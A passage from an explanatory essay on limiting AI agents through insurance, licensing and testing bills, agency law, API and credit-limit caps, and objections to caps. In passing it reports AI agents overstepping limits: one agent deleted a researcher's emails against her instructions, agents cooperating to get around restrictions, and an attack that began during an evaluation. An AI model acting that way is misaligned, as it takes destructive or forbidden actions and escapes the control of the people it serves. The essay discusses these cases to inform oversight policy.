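Mandatory insurance would help with the second problem. Boddy and Joseph want insurers to set premiums according to an agent's measured agency, and point out that car insurers once pushed for airbags. But an insurer may not need to measure agency. If a bank enforces a $1,000 daily limit on an agent that can only make payments, the insurer knows the most the agent can directly lose in a day. Insurers could therefore encourage caps even if no law requires them.

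### Licences and tests before release

Regulators could also decide who may build or run an agent. The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public. Pennsylvania already approves each company that operates delivery robots, and can bar one with a poor record. But the value of approval depends on how well the regulator can judge the system, and a licence alone doesn't limit how much damage a company's agent can do.

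A narrower Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, focuses on testing. Republican Senator Josh Hawley sponsored the bill, which was introduced in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a program to test the most advanced systems for dangerous behavior. Like the state laws, the bill defines those systems by how developers trained them. Developers would have to take part in the program before deploying a system, and the text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

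Tests can reveal dangers that no one foresaw when setting caps, such as agents cooperating to get around a restriction. Tsipursky wants evaluators to look for this in conditions that resemble real use. But a test covers only the situations that someone thought to include. Testing can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, so the evaluators needed reliable limits on the agents before they could test them safely.

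### Limits that already exist in commerce

Some legal scholars doubt that AI agents need many new rules. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) draw on the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a buyer for a company. That law relies partly on penalties to deter misconduct by human agents, but penalties don't deter software. Desai and Riedl therefore use the law to identify problems, such as agents exceeding their authority, and look for technical solutions.

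Their main solution, the API, already exists. An agent can affect another company's systems only through this kind of interface, which the company provides. The API specifies what information a request must contain, and the company's software can reject the request. An agent therefore can't buy anything without cooperation from a seller and usually a bank.

They illustrate this with a historian who asks an agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a copy for $24 million, because two sellers' pricing programs have been raising their prices in response to each other. (Pricing programs did this to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011.) The agent tries to buy the copy, but the price exceeds the historian's credit limit, so the card company declines the payment.

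The credit limit meets most of the conditions for an effective cap. The agent can't change it, it covers total spending, and it works even if the agent badly misunderstands its task. The card company also has its own reason to enforce the limit. Customers can add alerts for large purchases and dispute charges, and sellers can stop accepting orders from an agent that causes too many returns.

But the example works well because the price is absurd. If the historian has a $20,000 credit limit and the book costs $15,000, the payment may go through. They could dispute it, but they might lose because they told the agent to buy the book and set no maximum price. A credit limit protects the bank from a customer who can't pay, and may be far above what the customer wanted to spend.

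The argument is weaker still where no other company is involved. Desai and Riedl discuss OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer and had two million weekly users before OpenAI bought it. The agent can run any command the user could type, including ones that delete files, and there is no seller or bank to stop it. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that each extra interface an agent can use increases the risk of a mistake, and cite the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her emails against her instructions.

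For harms outside commerce, such as false or defamatory posts, they rely mainly on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They would also train agents to be loyal to the user and avoid conflicts of interest, as the law requires of human agents. These are rules about conduct, so their case that existing limits are enough is strongest for purchases, where someone else's money is at risk.

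### Objections to caps

A company could get around a legal limit on each agent by using more agents. The usual answer is to apply the limit to the owner, as brokers do when they cap a customer's total exposure across several exchanges. That works only if the regulator or bank can tell which agents belong to the same owner. NIST's work on identifying agents could therefore matter more than the size of the limit. Even so, a person who runs a downloaded model under several false names would be hard to catch.

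Critics can also point out that AI changes too quickly for fixed numerical limits. This is a serious problem for limits on training compute, as the efficiency example shows. It is less serious for spending limits, because a $1,000 limit stops the same payments however capable the agent becomes, although a more capable agent can do more harm with $1,000. Legislators could let companies set and regularly review their own limits, as trading rules do, but some companies would then set them too high.

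Limits also make agents less useful, though how much depends on the limit. In Du and colleagues' tests, limits fitted to each request reduced agents' usefulness far less than a short list of allowed tools did, but a statute can't set limits request by request. A ceiling on persistence might be especially damaging, because an agent needs persistence to finish any long task, and Boddy and Joseph themselves want a high setting for critical infrastructure.

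Finally, caps can favor large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and tests and may help write the rules, as Starship did for sidewalk robots. California spares smaller developers some of this cost by applying some duties only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company's agent can delete a customer's database as easily as a large company's can. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar trade-off for models that anyone can download, which spread power among more developers but make rules harder to enforce. Limits at the bank or the database would avoid some of these problems, since they would apply to every agent that uses the account, whoever built it.
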